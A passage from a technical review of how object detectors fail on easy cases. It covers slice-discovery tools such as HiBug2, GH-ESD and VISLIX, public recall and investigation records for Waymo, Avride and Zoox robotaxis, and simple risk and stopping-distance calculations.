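3. The software calculates the model's average performance for each single tag, then for pairs of tags, then for larger combinations.
4. It drops every slice with fewer than 10 examples. Adding a tag can only shrink a slice, so the software can also skip all combinations that contain a dropped one.
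5. It removes slices on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains them. It then sorts the rest by average performance, with the worst first.

With four attributes per slice, these shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination. Tagging takes up most of the running time, at around 30 minutes for 10,000 images with 50 parallel requests.

Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to four detectors, using 2,481 KITTI images with labels for cars and pedestrians. They counted a slice as weak if its average IoU was more than 0.2 below the detector's overall average. With three attributes per slice, they found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak slices per detector. The same object can belong to many slices, so these are not thousands of separate faults.

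They then compared each model's worst 10% of slices. On average, these overlapped by 86% among the four detectors, 73% among four models that estimate people's poses, and 31% among three models that classify bears. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors fail mostly because the task is inherently difficult, whereas classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. If so, a detector's worst slices are mostly hard cases for any detector, as the usual performance profile would suggest.

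But some groups had more similar models than others. Three of the four detectors were trained on COCO, and the pose models were four sizes of one design. The bear classifiers were a small network trained on 500 photographs per class and two general-purpose models not trained specifically for the task. A single influential tag, such as heavy occlusion, could also put hundreds of the same combinations at the bottom of every detector's list. And the comparison leaves out the other 90% of slices, where the easy cases are most likely to be.

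Chen and colleagues also tested whether the slices can be used to improve a detector. They trained one of the four detectors on 500 extra images chosen from its weak slices, which raised its mAP on a separate test set from 65.1% to 68.3%. With 500 random images instead, it reached only 65.5%. These figures are averages over five runs.

A smaller experiment suggests that such repairs can lower accuracy on other weak slices. One bear classifier recognised only 50% of sitting white teddy bears. After training on 20 more images of them, it recognised 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on weak slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on those that shared neither. Chen and colleagues suspect that the classifier had adapted too closely to the 20 images. They repaired only one slice, so the result doesn't show how common such losses are.

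### When the tags are wrong

Chen and colleagues' argument that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average is reasonable if errors are rare, but some automatic tags are wrong about half the time. Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to tag pedestrians in BDD100K, a driving dataset with many night scenes. In the samples they checked by hand, the tag "adult" was right 95% of the time, but "not blurry" only 48%.

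Once CLIP has tagged each pedestrian, a program called SliceLine searches for weak slices defined by one or two properties from a fixed list, such as skin colour or blur. It runs once with the measured error rates and once with rates corrected for wrong tags, and the method then merges the slices found in the two runs.

The correction helped on CelebA. For women in hats, it raised the measured error rate from 38% to 61%, closer to the true rate of 69%. But it overshot for people in hats without beards, raising the rate from 33% to 69% when the true rate was 51%. Even so, the method's seven highest-ranked slices included the six that were truly the weakest.

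A Faster R-CNN detector tested on BDD100K seemed to do worse on pedestrians that should have been easier to detect. Its corrected error rate was 12.6% for pedestrians tagged as not blurry, compared with 5.7% for all pedestrians in the test, which implies a rate of only about 2% for the blurry ones. All five of the weakest slices included the "not blurry" tag.

This is weak evidence because the tag is unreliable. The correction divides the measured difference in error rate between the two groups by a + b − 1, where a and b are the shares of "not blurry" and "blurry" tags that are right. With a at 0.48 and b at 0.71, this multiplies the difference by 5.3. Since a comes from only 60 examples, its true value could easily be 0.42, which would make the factor 7.7. A small chance difference between the groups could therefore look like a serious weakness. Another model was tested on Cityscapes, a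 set of street images on which "not blurry" was right 95% of the time. In that test, the tag did not appear on its own among the five weakest slices.

### Testing a suspected cause

Tags describe relationships poorly. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't specify that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Apple, uses longer phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model suggests reasons detection might fail, and the method draws further hypotheses from descriptions of regions in the test images.

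A second model, which takes both images and text, then judges whether each object fits a hypothesis. Its raw outputs for the words "yes" and "no" give a matching score between 0 and 1:

c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

GH-ESD accepts a hypothesis if, among objects with a score above 0.5, errors become more common as c rises. For example, if occlusion by a person causes misses, the clearest cases of it should have the highest error rate.

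To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called GESD from more than 12,000 images in COCO, KITTI and a collection of faces. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, and collected the errors. Three experienced researchers used the errors to define 21 weak slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the slices and correcting the labels.

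The main score is the share of a method's best-matching examples that really belong to the slice. These are the detection results:

| Method | 5 best matches | 10 best matches | 20 best matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBug2 with GPT | 73% | 63% | 53% |
| HiBug2 with Gemini | 77% | 63% | 52% |
| GH-ESD | 78% | 73% | 66% |

GH-ESD was better at finding examples of missed objects than of false detections, scoring 79% and 64% for the ten best matches. It also produced far fewer slices than HiBug2, 102 compared with 3,666. A language model matched 74% of GH-ESD's slices to one of the experts' slices, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The same model had generated GH-ESD's hypotheses, so the matching may have been biased towards their wording.

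The test set is also simpler than real data. The researchers replaced the detector's output with the correct answer wherever an error belonged to none of the experts' slices, so a method doesn't have to handle the many scattered errors that a real detector makes. GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" as a weak slice because the error trend was inconsistent, even though distance is one of the main causes of missed cars. This simplification could help explain the rejection, and the matching model may also be poor at judging distance.

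### Car detection errors that were really label errors

In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave their slice discovery tool to six experts in driver assistance and automated driving. Three examined a car detector trained and tested on PASCAL photographs rather than driving data. The detector had found 752 cars, missed 209 and made 186 false detections.

VISLIX represents each error by two sets of numbers, one for the object and one for a surrounding region twice as large. It groups similar errors and uses language models to explain each group. This produced 13 slices. One consisted mostly of errors at airports, where the detector reported trucks and aircraft as cars, or missed cars behind luggage carts. In another, the detector reported motorcycles as cars, and only 12% of its reports were correct.

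Some of the errors were in the labels. In the airport scenes, one expert found that the detector had correctly reported a car that the labeller had missed. In a slice of errors near buses, another expert found trucks that the labellers had marked as cars. A developer who trusted the labels might collect more airport and bus scenes to fix faults that the detector didn't have.

The explanations were sometimes wrong too. VISLIX attributed a dog detector's errors to confusion between dogs and towels or pillows, when the detector had more likely found only part of the dog. For chairs that were very small in the image, it attributed the errors to fabrics and reflective surfaces. Adding the object's relative size to the prompt did not reliably help. This is a serious weakness for a search that needs to separate easy objects from hard ones.

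One expert suspected that snow was a problem, searched for it, and adjusted a slider until the slice contained five false detections and eight misses. VISLIX reported a precision of 38% and a recall of 27%, which implies that the slice contained only three correct detections. The search covered only errors, and the software then added correct detections that closely resembled them. This made a low score likely from the start, so the result can't show how often the detector fails in snow.

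Searching thousands of small slices produces false findings even without this problem. Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects, whatever their properties. A random slice of 10 objects then has a 7% chance of containing at least three misses. Among 3,000 such slices, about 210 would appear to have a miss rate of 30% or more. If the developer tested those 210 on 10 new objects each, only about 15 would reach 30% again.

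GH-ESD has some protection against chance findings. In one version, Zhang and colleagues accept a hypothesis only if its correlation with errors is strong and statistically significant. The results of that version stayed stable after they corrected for the number of hypotheses. Their standard version uses the steepest rise in any part of the data, which makes a trend more likely to appear by chance.

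### Why an easy slice ranks low

These tools are poorly suited to finding an inverted profile, and even less suited to finding a smaller loss on easy cases. Most look for the highest error rates. SliceLine, the program that Gannamaneni and colleagues use, scores a slice as

score = 0.95 × (e_S − e) / e − 0.05 × (N − n) / n

where e_S is the error rate in the slice, e is the overall rate, n is the number of objects in the slice and N is the total. Any slice with a below-average error rate has a negative score, even if its rate is three times what it should be. Gannamaneni and colleagues also normally require a slice's error rate to be at least 1.5 times the average. HiBug2 has a similar limit.

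VISLIX could group misses of clearly visible cars into a slice, because it forms slices from errors without first checking how common those errors are. But the slice would also contain many correct detections, so its recall would be high, and an expert who sorted slices from lowest to highest recall would reach it late.

GH-ESD's trend test could in principle detect an inverted profile, where a detector does worse on easy cases than on hard ones. It would accept the hypothesis "a nearby pedestrian in plain view" if errors increased as pedestrians fit that description better. However, GH-ESD prompts the language model for reasons detection might fail, so its output is unlikely to include good viewing conditions. A tester would have to add those hypotheses by hand. The test would also miss a detector that has become worse on easy cases but still does better on them than on hard ones.

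### Comparing actual errors with expected ones

A better search would look for slices with more errors than their viewing conditions predict. It could work like this:

1. Record whether the detector found each object, along with the object's distance, occlusion and lighting.
2. Estimate the probability qᵢ that a detector would miss object i in those conditions.
3. Add up these probabilities in each slice to get the expected number of misses.
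4. Rank the slices by how far the actual number exceeds the expected one, relative to normal chance variation.
5. Test the highest-ranked slices on new drives.

If the objects are independent, the ranking score is

z = (actual misses − expected misses) / √(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))

In an invented test of 10,000 pedestrians, the two rankings would be almost opposite:

| Slice | Pedestrians | Expected misses | Actual misses | SliceLine score | z |
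|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, in plain view, daylight | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | 180 (3%) | −0.74 | 15.6 |
| Distant, in plain view, daylight | 3,000 | 600 (20%) | 590 (20%) | 0.52 | −0.5 |
| Half hidden, at night | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 410 (41%) | 1.90 | 0.6 |

SliceLine puts the easy pedestrians last, although the detector misses three times as many of them as expected. The new ranking puts them first.

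The expected number of misses is difficult to estimate. If developers fit the estimate to the same detector's results, it will include this detector's 3% miss rate for near pedestrians in daylight. The expected number then becomes 180, and the search no longer detects the problem. It could still find slices defined by some other property, such as reflective clothing, but not a general weakness in easy conditions.

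One solution is to estimate the probabilities from other detectors, or from an earlier version of the same one. The large overlap that Chen and colleagues found suggests that the same cases tend to be difficult for different detectors. But this approach would miss any fault that all the detectors share, such as the error many monocular detectors make when estimating distance from a car's height.

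Developers could also require that the predicted miss rate never rise as an object gets nearer or less hidden. A detector that did worse on very close cars than on slightly farther ones would then miss more of the very close cars than predicted. This would reveal detectors that do worse on easier cases, but not one whose miss rate on easy cases rose from 1% to 3% and was still lower than on hard cases.

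None of the discovery methods described here makes such a comparison. Gannamaneni and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by removing small pedestrians from the data, partly because size would otherwise have dominated the search. Kuznietsov and colleagues used a random forest to predict whether a detector would find each pedestrian. That model could supply the probabilities, but they used it to see which factors mattered most.

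Wrong labels would also affect this search more than an ordinary one. Suppose a detector misses 5 of 1,000 easy pedestrians and 400 of 1,000 hard ones, and each group also contains 10 labels where there is no pedestrian. If the detector correctly reports nothing there, the evaluation counts 15 misses in the easy group and 410 in the hard group. Label errors then account for two thirds of the apparent misses in the easy group and 2% of those in the hard group. Someone would have to check the images before treating an easy slice as weak, but with so few misses this would take little time.

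## Have vehicles on the road failed in ordinary situations?

Automated vehicles have failed in situations that most drivers would call ordinary. They have hit gates, changed lanes into neighbouring cars, driven into coned-off freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses in clear daylight. A weak detector could cause such failures, but so could errors in prediction, planning or a stored map.

Most of the public evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It investigates patterns in crash reports and publishes the reports that companies must file when they recall a defective product. (For a robotaxi, this kind of recall is usually a software update. It is unrelated to recall as a metric for detectors.) Companies write the recall reports themselves, so their explanations are less independent than an investigator's.

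### Avride's crashes in Dallas and Austin

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin by a fleet of about 200 cars. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. Investigators reviewed videos of all 16 and describe four kinds of failure:

- changing lanes into another vehicle or its path
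- failing to slow or stop for slow or stopped vehicles ahead
- failing to slow for or avoid vehicles entering the lane
- hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane

A stopped vehicle in the lane ahead is an ordinary situation, and it is an easy case if the vehicle is near, well lit and in plain view. The document doesn't give the number of crashes of each kind, or the lighting, weather or distance for any crash. NHTSA suspects "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which describes how the cars drove but not whether they had detected what they hit.

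Avride told Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, that its cars were mostly travelling at low speed and that other road users triggered many of the events. The second claim is hard to judge from a short description of a crash. For example, an Avride car in Dallas hit the open door of a parked pickup truck in December 2025, according to EVwire's *Avride faces NHTSA probe after 16 robotaxi crashes*. If the door had been open for some time, the car hit a stationary object that it should have seen, but if someone opened it just as the car arrived, few drivers could have avoided it.

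In August, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026), concerns only sideways movements. The cars could veer or merge into the next lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there. A safety operator was in the driver's seat during every crash, but operators might have too little time to intervene. The remedy restricts lane changes and blocks them when the software identifies a possible conflict. The remedy suggests a planning fault, but the filing says only that the system could make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", which is too vague to rule out an error in perception or prediction.

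The filing does not explain why cars hit stationary objects or failed to brake for stopped vehicles. These crashes are the most relevant to easy cases, and their cause is still unclear. The number of failures also depends on the source, since the filing refers to 21 incidents and NHTSA's opening document to 16.

### Gates, chains and poles

In May 2025, Waymo filed a recall over 16 collisions with gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or responded after detecting it. That explanation includes both perception and planning, and Waymo left the section for the cause blank.

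The filing groups gates with chains strung across the car's path. A closed gate in daylight should be easy to detect, but a chain is so thin that few laser pulses hit it, and from a distance it may be only a pixel or two thick in a camera image. If most of the 16 collisions involved chains, they are weak evidence about performance in easy cases. Waymo reports that a software version released in November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gives no figures.

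The Austrian business magazine trend mentions another Waymo recall, over problems recognising pole-like obstacles. A pole in plain view would be an easy case. The magazine's brief description is weak evidence that perception caused the collisions with poles, because it also describes Waymo's school-bus recall as a recognition problem, while Waymo's filing describes a fault in prediction.

Stationary objects are common in crash data more generally. In slides from February 2026, NHTSA (2026) analysed 144 frontal impacts of the "single driver" type, which covers collisions with objects, parked vehicles, pedestrians and animals. Of these, 111 (77%) involved stationary and other objects, a share that is high partly because the type excludes collisions with moving traffic. The objects included fallen debris, speed bumps, ropes and gate arms, some of which are much easier to see than others.

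### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June 2026 recall is the clearest official record of a possible perception failure on a public road. It covers the software in 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction.

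In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area incidents, it gives two possible causes, either or both of which may apply: the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error, because the system could recognise the zone and still rate driving into it as safer than the alternative. The second is a perception failure, but not necessarily a detection failure. A detector could put a correct box around every cone while the system failed to infer that the row of cones closed the lane. Ordinary measures of recall for individual objects would not reveal that mistake.

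Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, so the cars may have lacked current information about some closures, although the filing does not list a map error as a cause.

Waymo had updated every affected car by the end of June, but similar incidents continued. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back freeway traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, and the company suspended freeway service in its other markets.

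Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. In late November, Waymo was still working on a software fix and keeping its cars off freeways.

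These incidents show that a robotaxi can fail at something most drivers manage routinely, but we don't know how visible the cones and signs were. Roadworks often take place at night, when signs may be reflective but the workers and equipment around them are harder to see.

### Hazards the cars had already noticed

In several other failures, the car detected the hazard and then responded badly. Waymo's second November recall follows a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

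The perception system had evidently recognised the officer's signal, but the car stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. A test that scores each camera frame separately could miss this fault, because the detector may have been correct in every frame. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

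Waymo's recall over flooded roads also concerned how the car responded to what it detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop. Perfect flood detection would not have prevented this failure. The recall followed an incident in San Antonio in which a Waymo entered a flooded road at about 40 mph (64 km/h).

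The school-bus cases are more relevant to ordinary driving. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may cross the road. Bright lights on a large yellow vehicle should be about as easy to see as anything in traffic.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then driven on too early. The cause was an update first released in August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and should move.

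Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour. No collisions occurred.

This resembles a negative flip, because a change that presumably improved prediction elsewhere made the cars worse in a common and highly visible situation. It is the best example in these filings of an update harming ordinary driving. But the fault lay in prediction and its effect on planning, and Waymo doesn't say whether the update involved more training on difficult scenes.

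Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the company finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of NHTSA, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a January morning in Austin, a Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

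The Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

The immediate cause was therefore a human mistake, which the earlier fix to the prediction software couldn't have prevented. The question suggests that the car's software was uncertain about a bus that should have been easy to identify. But it could also have been a routine check before the car moved off, so it is only weak evidence of a perception problem. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause.

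On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether Waymo's school-bus fix works. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix was therefore insufficient, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period between the faulty update and the fix.

### Sudden braking in daylight

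A false detection can also cause a crash by making the car brake on a clear road. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of the company's test vehicles braked suddenly and unexpectedly. In each case, a motorcyclist hit the car from behind and suffered minor injuries. Both crashes happened during the day, in conditions Zoox had designed the system to handle.

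These incidents happened in daylight, so they are plausibly failures on easy cases, but there may have been something ahead when the vehicles braked unexpectedly. The perception system could have reported an object that did not exist, or it could have correctly detected a pedestrian on the pavement whom the prediction software wrongly expected to step into the road. PlanT 2.0's needless swerves in simulation, for example, were not perception errors. As in IIHS's test of pedestrian clothing, we would need the detector's output to tell these explanations apart.

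Crash reports are likely to understate how often cars brake without reason, because a false alarm causes only a jolt if nobody is following closely. Average precision (AP) similarly understates false alarms on empty roads.

### The dispute over what counts as ordinary

In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about how their vehicles behave around police, firefighters and ambulances. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, described cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and respond to these situations a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

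Safety engineers use the term functional insufficiency for a safety-relevant limit of a system that is working as designed, as opposed to a component fault. For example, a car may fail to interpret a flare correctly even though its camera works and its software runs as written. By using this term, Morrison treats the failures as design shortcomings that companies are responsible for fixing. He does not separate failures to detect from failures to respond. His letter names no company, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes.

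Waymo attributes its November recall over closed lanes to "unusual circumstances", while California's regulator refers to "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a situation that is rare for one driver can be frequent for a fleet. In 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. If a certain kind of lane closure occurred once every 100,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a decade, but Waymo's cars would meet it about 20 times a week.

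The answer also depends on whether "ordinary" means common or easy to see. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during normal drop-off hours, causing minor injuries. Children are a common hazard near schools, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. But this child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, which made the child hard to detect. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the surroundings, which is mainly a question about planning.

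A video appeared to show a Waymo running a red light in Dallas, and the company responded that the light "was heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. If so, an ordinary traffic light had become hard to see.

The table separates the two questions for the main Waymo cases. The answers are judgements based on the limited descriptions in the records.

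| Situation | Common for drivers? | Easy to see? |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with signals on, Austin | Yes | Yes, in clear daylight |
| Child near a school, Santa Monica | Yes | No, hidden by an SUV until late |
| Gates and chains | Yes | Gates usually, chains often not |
| Closed freeway lanes | Disputed | Unclear without the lighting and distance |
| Officer directing traffic | Fairly uncommon | Yes, until traffic hid the officer |
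| Flooded road | No | The car detected the water |

Only the school bus was clearly both common and easy to see, and the car stopped correctly before driving on. None of the cases is a confirmed example of a detector missing an object that was near, complete and in plain view. The Avride crashes may include such misses, but the public records aren't detailed enough to tell.

The dispute will probably become more practical. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, which announced the letter, that it has begun developing national performance standards for automated vehicles. To write them, it will have to decide which situations every vehicle must be able to handle.

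### Crash rates and missing comparisons

A list of failures does not include the similar situations that the cars handled well. The 12 school-bus citations, for example, fell within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles in that time, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. But a car doesn't meet a stopped school bus on most of those miles. The citations would represent 0.12% of encounters if the fleet met 10,000 such buses, or 2.4% if it met 500. The true failure rate would be higher if some violations went unnoticed.

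Without these totals, incident counts can make a system look worse on easy cases than on hard ones, even if it fails less often on the easy ones. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 encounters with clearly visible pedestrians and fails in 0.1% of them, and has 100 encounters with hidden pedestrians and fails in 5%. A regulator would see 10 failures on easy cases and 5 on hard ones, even though the failure rate is 50 times higher on hard cases.

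None of the records shows whether training neglected easy cases, either. To find out, investigators would need details of the training data and the detector's output during each incident. NHTSA can request information from companies, but its public documents on these cases include neither the training details nor the output.

In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars have about 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians per mile than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The comparison is Waymo's own, and the size of the difference depends on which human drivers and roads it uses as a benchmark.

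An independent Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but the newspaper's article, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), does not give the rate. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road.

Crash counts are much less useful without mileage. The Dallas Observer cites NHTSA figures of 118 crashes involving automated driving systems nationwide in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March. We can't tell from these numbers whether the cars became safer or drove less.

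Companies' own statistics also need outside scrutiny. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that flaws in the method behind Tesla's published safety figures could hide defects in the technology and encourage drivers to rely on it too much. This criticism doesn't show that Waymo's figures have the same flaws.

An accurate crash rate can still hide weaknesses in simple situations because it averages over all of a fleet's driving. It also depends on where a company lets its cars drive. For example, suspending freeway service removes closed freeway lanes from the data without improving the software's handling of them. An injury-crash rate would also leave out the 16 collisions with gates and chains, the cars that entered closed lanes without hitting anything, and the Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin, because nobody was hurt.

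## How much do easy-case errors matter for safety?

Public crash records seldom show how many similar encounters went well, so they can't tell us how much of the total risk comes from easy cases. Simple arithmetic can at least show when easy cases would matter most. The risk from one kind of situation is

risk = exposure × failure rate × consequence

Exposure is how often the vehicle encounters the situation. The failure rate is the share of those encounters in which the perception system misses an object for long enough to matter. The consequence is the average harm from such a miss.

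Suppose a fleet has a million encounters with people and vehicles in its path:

| Encounters | Number | Miss rate | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5.0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 67,000 | 14.9 |

The system is 50 times as likely to miss an object in a hard encounter as in an easy one, so it does not have an inverted profile. Two thirds of its misses still happen in easy encounters, because these are 99 times as common. Halving the miss rate in easy encounters would prevent almost as many misses as eliminating all misses in hard ones.

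An update could also increase total misses even if the system still missed hard cases more often than easy ones. If the update cut the miss rate on hard cases to 1 in 4,000 but raised the rate on easy cases to 1 in 50,000, the expected misses would rise from 14.9 to 22.3.

These totals count every miss as equally harmful. If a miss in a hard encounter did, on average, more than about twice as much harm as a miss in an easy one, hard encounters would account for most of the risk. That difference is plausible when the hard encounter is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, but an easy encounter can be a stopped truck on a freeway, and missing it could be fatal.

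How much a perception error matters also depends on the surrounding traffic. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates how often perception errors lead to vehicle failures, points out that missing the car ahead may do no harm if that car is pulling away.

### Why one missed frame rarely causes a crash

A camera that takes 10 frames a second gives the detector 10 chances a second to find an object. Tracking software links detections across frames, and when a detection is missing, it predicts where the object should be from its earlier position and speed. Another sensor may also pick up the object. If a camera and a lidar each missed 1 object in 1,000, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same object only 1 time in a million.

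This protection fails when the system repeatedly misses the same object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more misses lead to a crash.

Suppose a detector finds the stopped vehicle in 90% of frames. The chance of 14 misses in a row depends on how strongly one miss predicts the next:

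| Chance of a miss straight after a miss | Chance that 14 given frames are all misses |
|---|---|
| 10% (misses are independent) | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 82,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 39 |

Recall per frame is 90% in every row, so a benchmark that scores frames separately would give all three detectors the same score. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik et al., 2020) uses the same kind of model to test driving software in simulation. It varies the average detection rate and the typical length of a gap separately, because losing an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord et al., 2023) likewise uses a score that penalises the longest unbroken run of misses, since trackers usually smooth over flickering detections.

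Misses in easy cases may be especially likely to repeat. A distant car can flicker in and out of detection because tiny changes in the image move its score across the threshold. If a detector misses a near car in plain view, the cause is more likely to be something that will still be there in the next frame, such as an unusual shape. The same cause could affect several sensors, particularly if one network interprets all their data. If the lidar in the earlier example missed a tenth of the objects that the camera missed, 1 object in 10,000 would go undetected by both sensors, instead of 1 in a million.

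*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds in highway driving, emergency braking began late and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Once the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. Deliberate interference caused these gaps in perception, so the figures indicate how harmful a gap can be but not how often one occurs naturally.

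Much longer detection gaps occur in ordinary recordings. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a car almost directly ahead that had no matching detection for about 16 seconds. The detector, BEVFusion, uses cameras and lidar. The braking needed to avoid the car peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop. The detector may have registered something there, because a badly placed box also counts as a miss.

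False detections can also persist. In another example from Kaul and colleagues, a tracker reported a non-existent object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. They multiply the duration of such an error by the average deceleration it would require, which in this case gives 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h of needless slowing.

### Detecting an object in time to stop

Detection also has to come early enough. For a car moving at speed v, with a delay t before it starts to brake and a deceleration of a, the stopping distance is

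d = vt + v² / 2a

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² after a one-second delay takes about 77 metres to stop, 25 before braking and 52 while braking.

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 10 m | 8 m | 18 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 15 m | 19 m | 34 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 25 m | 52 m | 77 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 30 m | 75 m | 105 m |

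A few consecutive misses at the wrong moment use up this margin. If the car travelling at 25 m/s detects a stopped vehicle about three frames late, at 70 metres instead of 77, it will hit it at 33 km/h. If it detects the vehicle at 50 metres, it will hit it at 65 km/h.

Standard benchmarks cover little of this range. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a car 1.5 metres tall appears 14 pixels tall at 77 metres, below the 25-pixel minimum for even the hard level. The nuScenes benchmark stops scoring at 50 metres. Neither benchmark tests whether a detector would find a stopped car soon enough at freeway speed, even in perfect weather with nothing blocking the view.

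Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a metric based on how far away a detector works reliably. On a test track in Virginia, they collected 1,231 images of a red car and a pedestrian dummy at distances of 4 to 250 metres. The conditions were clear daylight, rain by day, rain at night, and rain at night under streetlights. The calculation has five steps:

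1. For each image, multiply the detector's confidence by the IoU of its box with the label, which gives a score y between 0 and 1.
2. Fit a smooth curve that gives the expected score at each distance.
3. Find the distances at which the scatter around this curve changes, and measure the scatter separately in each stretch between them.
4. Treat the scores at each distance as normally distributed, and calculate the probability that y exceeds a chosen quality limit y₀.
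5. Take the greatest distance x at which this probability exceeds a chosen level p₀.

In symbols,

PCD = max{x : P(y > y₀) > p₀}

Suppose two detectors both have an expected score of 0.6 at 60 metres, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20. If the minimum score y₀ is 0.5, the first detector meets it 98% of the time and the second 69% of the time. If the required pass rate p₀ is 90%, only the first counts as reliable at that distance.

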